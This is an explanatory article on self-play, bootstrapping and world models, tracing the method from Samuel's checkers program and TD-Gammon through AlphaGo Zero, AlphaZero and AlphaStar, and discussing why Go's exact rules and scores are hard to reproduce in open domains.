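# Self-play and bootstrapping as routes to better world models: the AlphaGo precedent and the difficulty of extending it to open domains

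## What self-play, bootstrapping and world models are

In self-play, a computer program produces its own opponents, tasks or partners and learns from the results. Bootstrapping means improving a learner by training it on targets made from its own outputs or estimates. A world model is whatever a learner uses to predict how things are and what would follow from an action.

Self-play and bootstrapping developed in research on board games. They became widely known in 2017 through AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that became the strongest Go player in the world without studying any human games. It is far less clear whether a similar method could improve a machine's picture of the world, rather than just its moves in a game.

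### A game with seven counters

Two players start with seven counters and take turns removing one or two. Whoever takes the last counter wins. This game is small enough to show all the parts of a learning program.

The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next move. With five counters on the table, for example, the policy might be to take one 70% of the time and two 30% of the time, with a similar rule for every other pile. The reward is the number the game returns, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner tries things out and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. It differs from supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer for every example, because the program is never told which move was right. The reward also comes late, so a program that has won after three moves must use a single number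 to work out how much credit each move deserves.

A value function helps with that. It is the learner's estimate of how well things will turn out from a given position. For the counters game, it can be a short table that gives an estimated chance of winning for each number of counters the program might leave its opponent. The program can start with 0.5 in every entry. A person can work out the correct table in a minute. Leaving three counters wins, because whatever the opponent takes, the program takes the rest. Leaving six wins because the program can then always get down to three. Leaving one, two, four or five loses against a good opponent.

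How good a move is depends on the opponent. If the program plays the rest of the game well, leaving four counters wins three games in four against an opponent who moves at random, but none against one who makes no mistakes. A program that trained only against the random player would keep rating four as a decent number to leave. Self-play corrects this because the same program moves for both sides. Once it finds the reply that beats a bad move, that move stops winning.

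In search, a program tries out possible continuations before choosing each move. With five counters on the table, it can check both its moves and every reply, and find that taking two counters guarantees a win. In a game this small, search alone is enough to play perfectly, so the program doesn't need to learn. Chess and Go have far too many continuations to check, so a program looks some way ahead and applies its value function to the positions where it stops.

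### Two senses of bootstrapping

Researchers use "bootstrapping" for two easily confused procedures, updating an estimate from a later estimate and training a model on its own outputs.

Updating from a later estimate goes by the name of temporal-difference learning. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, introduced the general method with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday 75%. The conventional way to learn is to wait for Saturday and compare each forecast with the actual weather. A temporal-difference method raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's figure comes in. In its simplest form the rule is one line:

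V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is a position, s′ is the next position the learner reaches, V is the value function, and α is a small number that sets how far each update goes. Suppose that in the counters game α is 0.1 and the program leaves six counters, which its table rates at 0.5. The opponent moves, and the program then leaves three, which earlier games have raised to 0.8. The entry for six becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53, before anyone has won. When the program later takes the last counter, the update uses the actual result, 1, in place of a later estimate, and the entry for three rises from 0.8 to 0.82. Over many games, the final results come to affect the values of the opening positions.

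Learning from a guess can work better than learning from the true outcome, even when that outcome will arrive shortly. Sutton gives the example of a game in which a player reaches a position never seen before, moves from it to one that long experience shows is lost 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the new position as good, whereas a temporal-difference method would rate it as bad because it led to a bad position. The second rating is better because the win was lucky. It would be wrong, however, if the bad position were a winning one whenever it was reached from the new position.

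Sutton tested the idea on a simple random walk, in which a token starts in the middle of a row of five squares and steps left or right at random until it leaves the row. The learner had to estimate, for each square, the chance of leaving on the right (the true values run from 1/6 to 5/6). He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. The method that fitted its predictions to the actual outcomes gave the worst estimates, because a close fit to ten walks is a poor guide to new ones. Methods that relied more on later predictions did better. Bootstrapping extracted more from the same walks but didn't supply any new ones, and this limit recurs wherever people hope to gain knowledge by having a system learn from its own output.

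Training a model on its own outputs works differently. The counters program could play a thousand games against itself, discard the losing side's moves and adjust its policy to imitate the rest. A language model, a program trained to predict text, can do the same. It writes many answers to a question, some procedure selects the good ones, and further training makes similar answers more likely. The improvement depends on the selection, because if the counters program imitated all its moves, its policy would on average stay the same.

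### Checkers and backgammon

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program learn from games against itself. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of board features, such as how freely each side could move. The program learned by changing the weights and by swapping features in and out of the sum from a list Samuel had drawn up.

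For self-play, he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. After each of its moves, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead, and adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. This was temporal-difference learning three decades before the theory, and Sutton calls it the earliest and best-known use of the method. Beta kept its weights fixed during each game and took over Alpha's weights if Alpha won. If Alpha lost three times, the program made a drastic and arbitrary change to Alpha's scoring, since it had probably reached a dead end.

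In a footnote, Samuel addressed a problem with this scheme. A scoring rule that only has to agree with its own later scores could do so by measuring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Earlier and later scores would then match perfectly, but the play would be worthless. To prevent this, he included a term for being ahead in pieces, fixed by hand so that learning could not alter it. This term set the direction of improvement. Samuel noted that with its sign reversed, the program would get better and better at giving its pieces away.

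After 28 games of self-play, Samuel's checkers program was approaching what he called "a better-than-average player". He reported that eight or ten hours of machine time were enough for a program to learn to play better than its author. The program improved considerably in the following years, though by then it was also studying games from the checkers literature. In a 1965 match against it, the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game across the board. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel conceded that the program still could not outplay the masters. Learning by adjusting weights had soon reached a plateau, and he attributed this to the list of features, which people had written and the program had no effective way of extending.

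The next success was in backgammon, with TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. It replaced the hand-weighted sum with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights that can form its own features. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the training. The network took in a position and estimated each side's chances of winning, with separate figures for wins that count double. At every turn, the program scored each legal move for the side to play, made the highest-scoring one and applied a version of the temporal-difference rule. The weights were random at first, so the play was too, and the first games took hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people.

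The result surprised Tesauro, who had not expected much. The network learned elementary tactics, such as hitting an opponent's exposed checkers, within a few thousand games, and subtler ideas after tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, the best network that received only the raw position had reached a strong intermediate level, matching Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made features. The self-taught network had no built-in knowledge of good play, but the rules supplied it with the legal moves for every roll and the correct result at the end of every game.

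To go beyond that level, Tesauro gave the network Neurogammon's features as well, and later added a shallow search. In 1991 the first full version lost a net 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session with Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Forty games is a small sample for a game with dice, and the judgement of experts who reviewed the program's moves is probably better evidence. They checked disputed moves by rollout, playing a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and counting the results. TD-Gammon itself often played those games, so its habits could bias the results, though the dice and the final count added no bias of their own. One of its findings was also tested outside the program. TD-Gammon rated an alternative above the standard way of playing certain opening rolls, a few top players tried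 the alternative in tournaments and did well, and the old move all but disappeared.

Tesauro thought the dice contributed a lot to the success. They forced the program into positions it would not have chosen, and they helped bring every game to an end, however badly both sides played. In a game without chance, a self-playing program can settle into a narrow set of positions and a poor strategy that works only against itself. Earlier researchers had seen this in checkers and Go. In the counters game, for example, a program that always makes the move it rates highest will play the same seven-counter game every time and never learn whether another move is better. Tesauro expected programs for games without chance to need some artificial source of variety.

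### Three kinds of world model

Both men were cautious about how far their methods would carry over to other fields. Samuel had picked checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, and he observed that many problems of economic importance lack such rules. He wrote that finding out the rules could in principle be part of the learning, but that this complication "might well be left until later". Tesauro noted that in robotics and financial trading, a learner may not be able to simulate its whole environment. A trading program may have only a fixed stretch of market history to learn from, whereas a backgammon program can generate as many games as it needs.

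These are reservations about the world model, and the term covers things as different as a rule book and common sense.

The exact rules of a game are the simplest world model. In the counters game, the model just subtracts the number of counters a player takes from the number in the pile. The rules of Go are longer but just as complete, and the rules of backgammon include the exact odds of every roll. Such a model is never wrong about what a move does, and a computer can run it millions of times with little computing power.

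A learned simulator is a function that a machine fits to a record of situations, actions and their results. Someone who had never heard the rules of the counters game could fit one by watching a few hundred games and recording, for example, that taking two counters from a pile of five leaves three. A program can then practise in the simulator much as it would with the actual rules. The record limits the simulator's accuracy, so if none of those games started with nine counters, its prediction for nine is a guess.

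The loosest kind of world model is a person's body of beliefs about things like tides, bus timetables and how a sister will react to bad news. A language model learns something comparable from text and stores it in its weights. This kind of world model has no complete list of possible situations or moves. It represents how things are as well as what would happen next, some of its parts contradict others, and nothing within it distinguishes false beliefs from true ones. It also covers far more than any game, which is why people want to improve it.

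TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero were given the exact rules of their games as world models, and those rules stayed the same throughout training. Training improved the policy and the value function, but everything these came to contain about good play already followed, in principle, from the rules. A person's picture of the world can improve in the same way, when she draws a conclusion from things she already believed. It can also improve when she learns that one of her beliefs is false. Could a system that got better at Go by playing itself improve its picture of the world in a similar way? If so, what would count as a game, and what would determine who won?

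## How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, while chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game. Because Go has so many possible continuations, a Go program depends on a good policy, which lets it ignore most legal moves, and on a good value function.

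### AlphaGo's human teachers

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, learned its policy from human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a neural network was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the expert's next move. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best previous program.

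The team then used self-play to improve a copy of this network. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because a network that faced only its latest version might learn tricks that worked only against that version. Training made the moves the copy had played more likely if it won the game and less likely if it lost. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

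The value function needed self-play for a different reason. When the team first trained a value network on the human games, it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could recall the game's result instead of evaluating the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play itself, and took one position from each of 30 million games. Training on these positions nearly closed the gap, with an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. There were far too few human games for this method, because AlphaGo had trained on only about 100,000, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*.

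During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one branch at a time and mostly explores the branches that look best. "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling, because earlier programs judged a position by quick, partly random playouts, much like the rollouts that experts used to check TD-Gammon's moves. AlphaGo averaged the result of one such playout with the value network's estimate. The team used the original policy network to suggest moves to the search because it worked better in this role than the improved copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the copy to pick the single best one.

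AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

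AlphaGo searched extensively to choose each move, but its policy did not learn from the search. If the search found that the best move was one the policy had rated poorly, AlphaGo played it, but had to find it again the next time a similar position came up.

### One network and 1,600 simulations

AlphaGo Zero trained its policy on the results of its own searches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), dropped the human games, the random playouts and the hand-made descriptions of the board. They also merged the policy and value networks into one:

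(p, v) = fθ(s)

Here s is the position, including the last few arrangements of the stones and whose turn it is, and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a v of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. Training began with random weights, so at first both outputs were meaningless.

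Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play through the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates that position once. Its p supplies a first guess about the moves available there, and its v goes back up the line to update the record of every move that led to it. For each move a in a position s, the program keeps three numbers:

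- P(s, a), the prior, is the probability the network gave the move at first sight.
- N(s, a) counts the simulations that have gone through the move.
- Q(s, a) is the average value those simulations returned.

At each step down the tree, the simulation takes the move with the largest Q + U, where U is a bonus for moves that deserve a closer look:

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves in s) / (1 + N(s, a))

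The constant c sets how much the search explores. A move's bonus is larger when its prior is high and shrinks with repeated visits, so the search starts with the moves the network rates highly and gradually relies more on how they have turned out.

Suppose c is 1 and the moves in some position have had 100 visits in total, so the square root is 10. The figures for two of the moves are as follows.

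| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.60 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.07 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.10 | 0.70 |

The next simulation goes through B. A has had most of the visits because the network initially gave it a much higher probability. But B has done slightly better in its four visits, which are too few to show which move is stronger.

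If the next simulation through B returns −0.4, B's average falls to 0.40 and its total to about 0.48, and the search goes back to A. If B's average stays at 0.60 instead, B gets about fifty visits in a row before A's slowly growing bonus brings the search back to A. If both averages then stay the same and the search doesn't return to any other move, B ends the 1,600 simulations with about 1,290 visits (81%) and A with about 290, although the network gave B a probability of 5%.

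The program turns these counts into search probabilities, which it writes as π:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s, b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all the moves in the position. The temperature τ controls how sharply the program favours the most visited move. With τ at 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, 0.81 for B and 0.18 for A. Visit counts are more reliable than averages because one lucky simulation can raise the average of a rarely tried move, but a move collects hundreds of visits only if it keeps doing well.

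AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each self-play game at random according to these probabilities, and after that it always played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the start of every search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any legal move but could still reject bad ones. Tesauro had predicted that games without dice would need an artificial source of variety, and these random choices supplied it.

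### How training stored the correction

At the end of a game, the program applied the rules to work out who had won. It then stored every position from the game with two labels: the search probabilities π, and the result z, which was 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusted the weights θ to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

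The first term measures how wrong the network was about the result. When v was 0.6, the term is 0.16 if the player won and 2.56 if the player lost.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search's, π, and is smallest when the two are equal. In the example, p gave A 0.60 and B 0.05, while π gives A 0.18 and B 0.81. Counting all the other moves as one, the term is about 2.5, and it would fall to about 0.5 if p equaled π. Most of the excess comes from B, so training mainly raises B's probability.

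The last term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its data. The c in this term is a small constant, unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

A single training step changes p only slightly, but the change carries over to other positions because the network uses the same weights for all of them. When a similar position comes up, B starts with a higher prior. The search therefore reaches B sooner and can use the simulations it saves to look further ahead, where it may find something else the network had missed.

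DeepMind ran self-play, training, and testing at the same time on separate machines. The best network so far played 25,000 games against itself per round, and training used positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. This threshold made replacement by luck unlikely, since a new network only as strong as the current best would pass about 2% of the time.

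To save computing time, the program resigned games it rated as clearly lost, so its own estimate decided the winner of those games instead of the final score. To check these estimates, the team had it play one game in ten to the end. They set the resignation threshold so that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned.

### Search as a step of policy iteration

The network can improve by learning from a search that relies on the network itself. This loop is a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation works out how well the current policy does from each position. Policy improvement uses those values to choose better moves, which gives a new policy to evaluate.

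The method can be applied exactly in the counters game. Suppose both players start by moving at random. Evaluating this policy shows that a player who leaves three counters wins 75% of the time and one who leaves four wins 37.5% of the time, so the improved policy is to take two from a pile of five. The same calculation for the other piles gives perfect play after a single round.

Go has far too many positions to list in a table, so AlphaGo Zero approximated both steps. For improvement, search started from the network's policy and returned a better one for the position on the board, which is why Silver and colleagues describe search as a policy improvement operator. For evaluation, AlphaGo Zero used the final scores, because each score z is a sample of how well the searching player does from a given position. Training the network on both results also changed its output for positions that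 no game had reached. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later interpreted this cycle as search amplifying a policy and training distilling the result.

The loop needs search, final scores and training. Without search, the network would only imitate its own moves. Without final scores, v could settle on any estimates that agreed with one another, a problem Samuel dealt with by fixing the value of pieces by hand. Without training, every search would start from the estimates of the same unchanged network, as AlphaGo's did. Guo and colleagues had already trained a network to imitate tree search in Atari video games, but their search never used the network, so there was no second round of improvement.

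Unlike TD-Gammon, which learned mainly from its own later estimates, AlphaGo Zero trained v on the actual result of each game. That target is noisier, because a single blunder can turn a winning position into a loss, but the noise averages out over millions of games. AlphaGo Zero bootstraps its policy instead, by training it on the program's own searches.

### Results against earlier programs

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, that is more than nine years of thinking time, so DeepMind ran many games in parallel. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee match, with two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero won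 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips against its opponent's 48.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-play. To measure the network's contribution, the team trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

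A comparison with a network trained on human games gives clearer evidence about self-play, because both networks had the same design. The team trained this second network to predict the moves of strong players on an online Go server and paired it with the same search that AlphaGo Zero used. The human-trained program played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

The two networks had learned different things. On a separate collection of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-taught network 49.0%. But the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These errors are from the paper's table of results, but its main text states the reverse.) This gap is weaker evidence than the gap in playing strength, because the human-trained network had less opportunity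 to learn about winning. The team had given game results only a hundredth of the usual weight in its training, to stop it from memorising them.

Predicting what an expert will do is a different skill from knowing what wins. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who did not work on the project, told Quanta Magazine that a program that learns by imitating people can learn only to imitate them, and that in many complex situations there are new insights it will never reach.

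The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The strongest opponent available was AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against leading professionals in online games in January 2017. Master had the same network design and learning algorithm, but it had started from human games and kept some hand-made features and random playouts. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11. The result shows that a program trained without human material can beat one that used it, though it doesn't prove that the human games held Master back.

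The team rated all these programs in a tournament with five seconds a move. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858, the version that beat Lee Sedol 3,739 and the version that beat Fan Hui 3,144. The team included the games against Fan and Lee in the calculation because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high.

The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's network without its search. It played the move with the highest probability in p and reached a rating of 3,055, close to that of the program that beat the European champion by searching ahead on 176 graphics processors. The network had learned from a huge number of earlier searches during training, so it could play well without searching. Even so, search still added more than 2,000 points at the end of the 40 days. The policy learns from the difference between its own move choices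 and those of the search, so it would have nothing left to learn if p and π were the same.

Other groups have since repeated the result. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes several open-source programs built on the same method, including ELF OpenGo, which beat professional players after two weeks of training on 2,000 graphics processors. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that a later program, KataGo, learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo.

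### Corner openings and ladders

The team saved games from different stages of the first run, and these somewhat resemble a person's progress in learning Go. After three hours of training, the program captured stones greedily, as beginners do. After 19 hours, its play reflected the basics of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. A game from hour 70 contained several battles across the board, and White won it by half a point.

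During the three days, the program also rediscovered several common joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players have worked out over centuries. It later dropped some of these in favour of variations that professionals had not known. At 47 hours, for example, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also play often, but it later found a new variation and played that more. The human-trained network had no comparable way to find such variations, because it learned only from moves that people had already played.

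Ladders are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero understood them much later in its training than Silver and colleagues expected. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture some stones, and the other has only one move that escapes. The attacker then has only one move that renews the threat, and the pattern repeats one step further along the diagonal until the threatened stones reach the edge of the board, where they are captured, or meet a friendly stone, which saves them. A teacher can explain this in a minute, and the pupil can then trace the diagonal across the board to see how any ladder will end.

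"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" does not explain why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late. A likely reason is that a ladder can run for dozens of moves, and its outcome may depend on one stone in the opposite corner. A search of 1,600 simulations seldom follows a single line that far, so it would often stop before reaching that stone. The network then has to learn the pattern from the results of whole games, which depend on many things besides ladders.

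Programs of this kind continued to have trouble with ladders. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) points out that ELF OpenGo often misplayed them despite its strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found a different and more damaging weakness in KataGo. Self-play can therefore produce a program that beats every professional but still has gaps a beginner would notice. It corrects a mistake only if the mistake comes up in the program's own games and the search or the final score exposes it.

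### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues kept the loss function and the search but removed several things that had suited Go in particular. AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change what a position means in Go. It does in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero trained without the extra examples. AlphaZero also allowed for draws, with a z of 0. It dropped the 400-game test and always used the latest network for self-play.

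The team trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The chess network overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours, and the shogi network overtook the champion program Elmo after two. These short times depended on 5,000 specialised chips playing the training games in parallel.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none in a 100-game chess match against Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the conditions, including the fixed minute per move, which kept Stockfish from choosing when to spend more time. In a later match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with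 a strong library of openings. The hardware still differed, since AlphaZero ran on specialised chips that Stockfish could not use. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo and 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

AlphaZero searched far more selectively than its opponents. In chess, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million, and it still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues trace AlphaZero's search for one move in the match against Stockfish, from the first hundred simulations to the millionth. As with moves A and B, the search considered one promising move, pushing a pawn to c6, but settled on another pawn move, to d5.

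The team had to supply the rules of each new game. AlphaZero used them in every simulation to work out which moves were legal and what position each one led to, and at the end of the game to decide the result. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned its own model of the game for its simulations, but it still took its results from the real game.

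## What Go provided that open domains lack

An open domain is a field with no complete list of rules, no final score and no exact simulator. Most practical questions belong to open domains, including whether closing a town's high street to cars would help its shops. A program could argue both sides of that question against itself millions of times, much as AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. But there is little reason to expect the same kind of improvement, because AlphaGo Zero's training used five features of Go, all of which are missing here.

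### Five conditions

The rules of Go are exact, and a computer can apply them with very little computation. AlphaGo Zero applied them in every simulation of its search, so each simulated line of play led to the position those moves would produce in a real game, even if the network misjudged that position. To simulate shoppers on a high street, a program would have to learn a model of their behavior from past records, and its errors would accumulate. If it got each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 100 steps of a chain right only 37% of the time.

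Every game of Go also has a winner under the rules, however badly both sides play. People end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, which takes some skill. KataGo instead trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive, so a short piece of code can score any position. This lets a program start from random weights, because the results it learns from are correct even if its first games are nonsense. By contrast, a judge has to know something about shops to pick the better of two bad arguments about the high street. The council could wait for the sales figures, but these take years to arrive, and other things will have changed by then.

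Go is a two-player zero-sum game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so two copies of a program cannot both do well by cooperating. If Go gave both players points for a long game, the copies could learn to stall. Self-play also keeps the opponent well matched, which matters because a program learns little from a result it could have predicted. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, compared with an average of about 0.08 bits when one player has a 99% chance of winning. *SPIRAL*, a training method for language models, keeps both properties by having a model play zero-sum games against improving versions of itself.

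The rules of Go were also the same in training and in matches, so each move AlphaGo Zero made had the same effect in both. In an open domain such as retail, a program that learned from last year's shoppers would have to advise on next year's, who may have moved house or started buying online.

Finally, nothing outside a game of Go affects its result. The position on the board and the few earlier positions that the rules refer to determine which moves are good. What happens on the high street depends on things no one would think to include in a model of it, such as a supermarket opening on the ring road.

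Lecture slides from Harvard on AlphaZero also describe its games as deterministic and fully observable, with no dice or hidden cards. Self-play can work without either property, since TD-Gammon learned a game with dice and self-play programs have beaten professionals at poker.

### Computation in place of data

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, suggests asking of any system that trains on its own output, "where does improvement come from?" The system can improve by using computation to work out things already implicit in what it had, or by getting new data. Without either, there is no reason to expect it to improve.

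Branwen argues that computation can stand in for data in the special case of AlphaZero, because every fact about good play in Go follows from the rules. A program can compute what happens after a certain move instead of recording a real game, and the result is as good as an observation.

The counters game shows this on a small scale. Its two-sentence rules do not state that leaving three counters wins, but anyone can work that out from them. Go differs only in how much calculation is required. A short program that contained the rules and tried every continuation would play perfectly if it could run for long enough. AlphaGo Zero began with all the information it needed, and its training approximated the result of that enormous calculation.

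Calculation alone can't give the number of shoppers who come to the high street by car. Someone has to count them. Computation can help once the counting is done, for example by working out what the figures imply for parking. Open domains therefore contain some questions that a program can answer by computation alone and many that it can't, and the two are often mixed together.

MuZero, which learned its own model of each game, falls between these cases. Branwen points out that a learned model may have missed a rule, and searching it more deeply would then only produce more confident mistakes. MuZero avoids this by continuing to play the real game, which exposes the errors. A language model trained on its own longer chains of reasoning has no such check. It can learn to reach its best existing answers faster, but it learns nothing new about the external world. Branwen adds that there is much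 less outside logic, mathematics or Go than there is outside language.

### What self-play guarantees

The zero-sum condition matters for a mathematical reason as well. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing policy alone:

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ

Here Vᵢ is player i's expected result, π is the set of all players' policies, and π₋ᵢ is the set of policies of everyone except i. A program that plays itself and can find no way to beat itself has reached an equilibrium.

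Noam Brown, who built several of the leading poker programs, told the Lex Fridman Podcast that any finite two-player zero-sum game has an optimal strategy that is guaranteed not to lose. This means that in a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, the strategy will not lose on average against any opponent, including one the program has never met. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), which Brown co-wrote, adds that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

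It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the program finds. Suppose two separate training runs each reach an equilibrium of Go, and let v be Black's expected result under perfect play. The first run's Black policy secures at least v against any opponent, and the second run's White policy holds any opponent to at most v. When these two policies play each other, Black's expected result is therefore v, the same as if they had trained together.

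This argument fails when players need to cooperate. Driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France are both equilibria and work equally well, but a driver who has perfected one will crash in the other country. A program that learned to drive only with copies of itself could settle on either side, and further practice would never show it that the people it was going to meet used the other. The 2022 paper therefore says that self-play alone no longer guarantees good performance with people in cooperative games, "even with *infinite* compute and memory". Its example is a cooperative game in which players can send each other messages, where copies trained together from scratch would almost certainly not end up using English.

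Brown returned to the subject in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. The newsletter article *Noam Brown's interview with Latent.space* quotes him as saying that outside two-player zero-sum games, a player doesn't want a merely defensive policy and will end up with "really weird behavior".

### StarCraft and the problem of cycles

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee does not cover the simplest kind of self-play, in which a program always trains against its latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program never improves. One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains each new version against a mixture of all the earlier ones. The mixture then approaches the equilibrium, which is to play each option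 a third of the time.

AlphaGo Zero had little trouble of this kind with Go, because a version that beat its predecessor was usually better against everyone. In the video game StarCraft II, by contrast, many strategies beat one another in cycles. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only what their own units can see. Among one faction's units, for example, Immortals tend to beat Stalkers, Stalkers beat Void Rays, and Void Rays, which fly, beat Immortals.

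*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of human players. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong players, so it built a league of programs with different roles. Three main agents, one for each faction, trained to beat every opponent and more often played those that gave them the most trouble. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while six league exploiters trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players.

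The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. In games against people on the official server, the final agents rated above 99.8% of ranked players. In smaller experiments on a single map, main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Agents trained only by plain self-play reached 1,519, nearly as high as main agents trained with their usual training mixture, but they forgot more. On average, their win rate against their most difficult past version was 46%, compared with 71% for the usual mixture.

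AlphaStar also needed human games. At each step, a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions, and it learns whether it has won only after thousands of steps. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so it stops using them before it has learned to use them well. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained every agent to imitate human replays, which was enough to beat 84% of players, and then penalised agents for straying too far from human play. In their small experiments, an agent without human data reached a rating of only 149, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" opponent scores 418.

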